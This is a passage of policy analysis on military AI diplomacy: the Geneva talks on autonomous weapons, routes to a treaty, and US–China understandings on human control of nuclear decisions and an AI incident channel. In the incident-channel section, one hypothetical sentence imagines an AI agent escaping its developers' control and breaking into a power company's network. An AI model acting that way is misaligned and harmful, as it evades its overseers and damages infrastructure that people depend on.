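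The drafts from the last night also suggest that Russia alone did not decide the outcome. By 2:00 on Saturday the majority had given up its demand for a binding protocol to try to satisfy both Russia and the United States. If Russia had accepted that draft, the conference would have agreed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, without settling its legal form. Russia's final objections removed some useful wording, but the majority had already dropped the commitment to a treaty, and there is little reason to think that Washington would have accepted that commitment if Moscow had.

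Majority voting would have let negotiations start, but it would not have made Russia or the United States join the resulting treaty. Russia could have ignored any protocol the majority adopted, as it ignored the landmine ban. No treaty is likely to bind the major powers soon, mainly because of their own interests. The consensus rule better explains why the other countries did not start writing one.

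Consensus also makes governments' stated positions a less reliable guide to what they would accept. A government that expects Russia to block a treaty can support one without expecting to be bound by it, which pleases campaigners and embarrasses Russia. Some of the 98 supporters might have raised objections if negotiations had begun. Britain, Japan and South Korea opposed the protocol but never had to block it themselves, so the conference did not show whether they would have joined a compromise if they had been the only countries left outside it.

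### A treaty outside the convention

Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate it outside the CCW. Shortly before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to act elsewhere.

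Their best argument is that a group of willing states could write stronger rules, and sooner. It could adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which had no chance of staying in the text through the last night of talks in Geneva. Docherty's figure of 15 months is realistic for such a group, since Norway and its partners took about that long to agree on the text of the cluster munitions ban. The experts in Geneva will not report until 2028, and armies are already using some of the weapons under discussion.

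A process outside the CCW could also include more countries. Only 128 states belong to the convention, and on the last day of the conference the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several non-members. However, inviting more states does not guarantee that more will attend. Stop Killer Robots counted 96 states at the informal talks in New York in May 2025, which were open to every UN member.

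The main argument against leaving the expert group is that the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay away. Russia told the General Assembly in 2023 that the group was the only suitable forum, partly because it includes the states most active in research. The United States said that year that it did not support a parallel process or anything else that undermined the group's central role. Both countries benefit from keeping the talks in a forum where they have a veto, but they are also right that a treaty cannot restrain them without their consent.

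Some current supporters might not join the treaty either. Ukraine's willingness to accept a CCW protocol does not mean it would give up autonomous weapons while Russia kept them. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the Baltic states abstained in 2024, which suggests that these governments may want Russia to take part in the talks. Poland and the Baltic states have since left the landmine ban for a similar reason. Belgium might join, but its forces would then have to operate in NATO alongside American and British units that used the banned weapons, and the treaty would need rules for that.

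Governments can still protect their own interests when they negotiate a treaty without the major powers. Egypt, which supports limits on autonomous weapons, objected in the First Committee in 2023 that governments had developed the landmine ban outside the UN. It said the treaty was unbalanced because it gave too little weight to legitimate military uses of mines, especially in countries with long borders, and complained that it did not oblige states to clear mines they had laid on foreign soil. Egypt also said that the governments that drafted the cluster munitions ban had defined the weapon to suit certain countries' own products.

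The General Assembly offers a route between these two. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three. China abstained but joined in 2020, which shows that a rival of the United States can accept a binding treaty after others have adopted it. However, the treaty regulates exports and does not require any country to give up its own weapons. Russia has never joined, and the United States signed but said in 2019 that it would not ratify.

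Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same by working in the CCW until 2028, then taking the text to New York if one or two countries blocked it. China, India and the American allies would help write the rules, so they would find it harder to dismiss the treaty as somebody else's project. But Russia and the United States could spend those two years weakening the text, as they did in September 2026, and then decline to join. To avoid this, supporters would have to decide in advance which provisions, such as a ban on weapons that target people, they would not trade for consensus, and be ready to leave the CCW talks if they lost them.

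## Direct understandings between the United States and China

On 20 November 2026, the day before the Geneva conference ended without a commitment to a treaty, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a limit on military AI. The United States and China had reached an understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024 and another about AI incidents in September 2026. All three are political promises between rivals, made without a treaty or a coalition. The nuclear understanding is the only one for which the two governments' accounts clearly match on a rule for the use of force.

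### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. The South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that they would promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, but they made no such promise. Their officials met in Geneva for one day in May 2024. Both sides called the meeting constructive but issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had complained about American technology restrictions, which Washington had refused to negotiate over. No second round took place before Biden left office.

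The United States also wanted China to promise that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House disclosed in 2024 that China had refused, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Experts told GZERO that China had signalled at the UN that it supported human control of powerful weapons, but had avoided direct official statements about it. In September, China declined to sign the Seoul text, which included a passage on nuclear weapons.

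Two months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting but described the nuclear commitment in nearly the same words.

The Lima commitment is narrower than the Seoul passage, which called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. Britain, France and the United States had used almost the same wording in 2022. The Seoul wording would cover a system that warns a president of incoming missiles, whereas the Lima wording covers only the decision itself. If software reports an attack and recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to accept it, a human still makes the decision, but mostly on the software's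 advice. It is unclear under the Lima statement whether that counts as "control". The wider wording may be one reason China refused to sign in Seoul.

Neither country can check whether the other is keeping this promise, because nuclear command systems are among governments' most closely guarded secrets. Even so, the Lima statement is probably the best example in military AI of a rival accepting an allied principle. Three NATO members adopted the principle in 2022, American officials pressed China to do the same, and China accepted a shorter version without joining the allied text. It is unclear how much the American pressure mattered, because Chinese leaders have their own reasons to keep nuclear decisions under human control.

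### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The leaders sounded further apart. On the day they met, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development should always be under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

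After the visit, the two governments published separate lists of results, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both lists include a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American list uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. This discrepancy is a reason for caution when only one government describes what both have agreed, even though the name itself hardly matters.

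Neither list defines an "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese AI agent escaped its developers' control and broke into an American power company's network, a prompt warning from China might persuade the United States that the break-in was an accident and not an attack. But to give that warning, China would have to admit an embarrassing failure and, if the agent belonged to its armed forces, perhaps reveal a secret programme.

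An armed drone that malfunctioned near Taiwan might fall under this channel or a separate military one. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That is only a promise to reach an agreement, and the published list does not connect it to AI.

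Channels like these should be relatively easy for rivals to accept because, in the coordination model, neither side gains from an accidental war. Each government could also partly check the other's compliance. It might never learn about incidents that the other chose not to report, but it would soon learn whether the other answered its messages. In February 2023, China's defence ministry turned down a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

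China's government welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue aimed to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. This agenda mainly concerns the most capable AI models in general, so it would affect weapons only indirectly.

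### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached a "very important" agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing it in three ways, which would have very different effects:

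| Bessent's description | Software starts a large missile attack by itself | Drones choose their own targets in a battle that officers ordered | A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans "always" involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | Forbidden | Forbidden unless people take part in the decisions | Forbidden unless people take part in the decision |
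| AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Forbidden | Depends on what counts as "major" | Probably allowed |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human involved | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The word "involved" is as vague as "major". A person could be involved by approving each target, by ordering the operation, or by watching a screen while software runs it. On the least demanding reading, an officer who sent a thousand drones into battle would satisfy the rule before any of them picked a target.

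That narrow reading is the most plausible. American policy allows autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon is setting up a command to buy more of them. Bessent named no weapon or programme that either country would change. If the leaders had agreed that a person must take part in every military decision, both armed forces would have had to reconsider weapons they already use, including automatic missile defences.

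The Chinese account does not confirm even the narrow version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua did not mention military operations or any agreement about them. Xi had used nearly the same phrase about AI development in general at the White House in September, so Bessent may have given a military meaning to a standard Chinese position. Or Xi may have said more in private than Beijing wanted to publish.

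Trump described the agreement more vaguely than Bessent did, saying that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, Reuters reported. The administration also had a reason to emphasize any agreement, since Reuters judged that Trump's trip to Asia had produced few tangible victories. Bessent took part in the diplomacy, so his statement is evidence that the leaders discussed the subject. But he runs the Treasury, not the armed forces, and a television interview is a weak record of a military commitment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

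Neither country could easily catch the other breaking the agreement. China would notice an American attack but could not tell whether a person or a program had started it. Finding out later would be little help if the attack had already begun a war.

### The limits Washington sets

The American government is willing to talk to China about AI but rejects international control of the technology. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said the United States rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan.

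The United States refused the A Coruña text and opposed the UN talks, yet it reached understandings with China, its main rival, on a related subject. This is partly because, in a bilateral dialogue, the United States can choose the agenda and stop talking whenever it likes, and other countries cannot outvote it.

Kratsios's statement leaves little room for an international inspectorate or a treaty body, but it does not obviously rule out verification between two countries, such as American and Chinese officers exchanging sealed records of drone strikes. Neither government has announced any such arrangement.

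### Common interests or empty promises

One can read these understandings as proof that rivals can agree on military AI where their interests coincide. The two governments reached them while competing bitterly. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, and the leaders still met three days later. Bessent argued that competition had "nothing to do" with whether a human should be involved in launching a major operation. A common interest in avoiding accidental war seems to have been enough to keep the two governments talking, despite little trust between them.

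A more sceptical reading is that both governments promised only what they already intended to do, and this is largely right for the nuclear statement. The United States had adopted a more detailed version of the rule two years earlier, and no leader has an obvious reason to let software decide whether to start a nuclear war. An autocrat who has spent years gathering power has even less reason to give that decision away. The narrow version of the Shenzhen understanding likewise requires little that either government did not already intend to do.

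The incident channel would require slightly more, because officials would have to staff it, agree on what to report, and sometimes tell a rival about a failure they would prefer to hide. These are small commitments compared with giving up a weapon, but the channel could be useful without larger ones, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement was. It would be much less useful if the two sides never agreed on what counts as an incident.

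A promise that requires no sacrifice today could also become harder to keep. If faster missiles shorten the time for a decision, some officers may argue that only software can respond quickly enough. Opponents of giving software the decision could then cite the Lima statement, and a president who approved the change would be breaking a public promise. This might delay the change, but it would not reassure the other side, which could not see whether the change had happened. A government that feared its rival had already given software control might do the same.

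Washington and Beijing share some interests, and so far they have agreed only on promises that require little of either. That record is almost no evidence of whether they could agree to limit weapons they want. Better evidence would be an agreement to restrict a weapon that at least one of them is building, such as drones that attack people without human approval.

Making the existing promises legally binding would not help much, because a treaty that repeated Bessent's words would still leave "major" and "involved" undefined, and violations would be no easier to detect.

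### Russia and the next summit

Russia was not a party to any of these understandings, but this does not prove that it refused to join, since neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have offered it the Lima or Shenzhen commitments. *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Vladimir Putin said at the three-way summit in Shenzhen that Russia was ready to strengthen international cooperation on governing AI. The topics it lists from the three leaders' joint declaration include UN reform, energy and nuclear risks, but not AI.

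The gap matters most for nuclear weapons. Russia has a far larger arsenal than China, and it inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. Experts generally believe people still have a role in it, but Russia has not made the commitment that Biden and Xi made in Lima. The three leaders' promised dialogue on nuclear risks would be a natural place to ask for one. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda.

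Russia's absence matters little while the United States and China make only shallow promises to each other. It would become a serious obstacle if they tried to limit useful weapons. The American armed forces also prepare to fight Russia, so the United States would be reluctant to give up a type of drone in an agreement with China while Russia kept it. Russia complained about the INF Treaty for a similar reason.

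Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are the main unfinished business, according to AsiaOne. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new text on military AI is more likely to come from the two leaders than from the whole group. They could begin by publishing the Shenzhen understanding in both languages. They also still have to define "incident" and finish a military memorandum.
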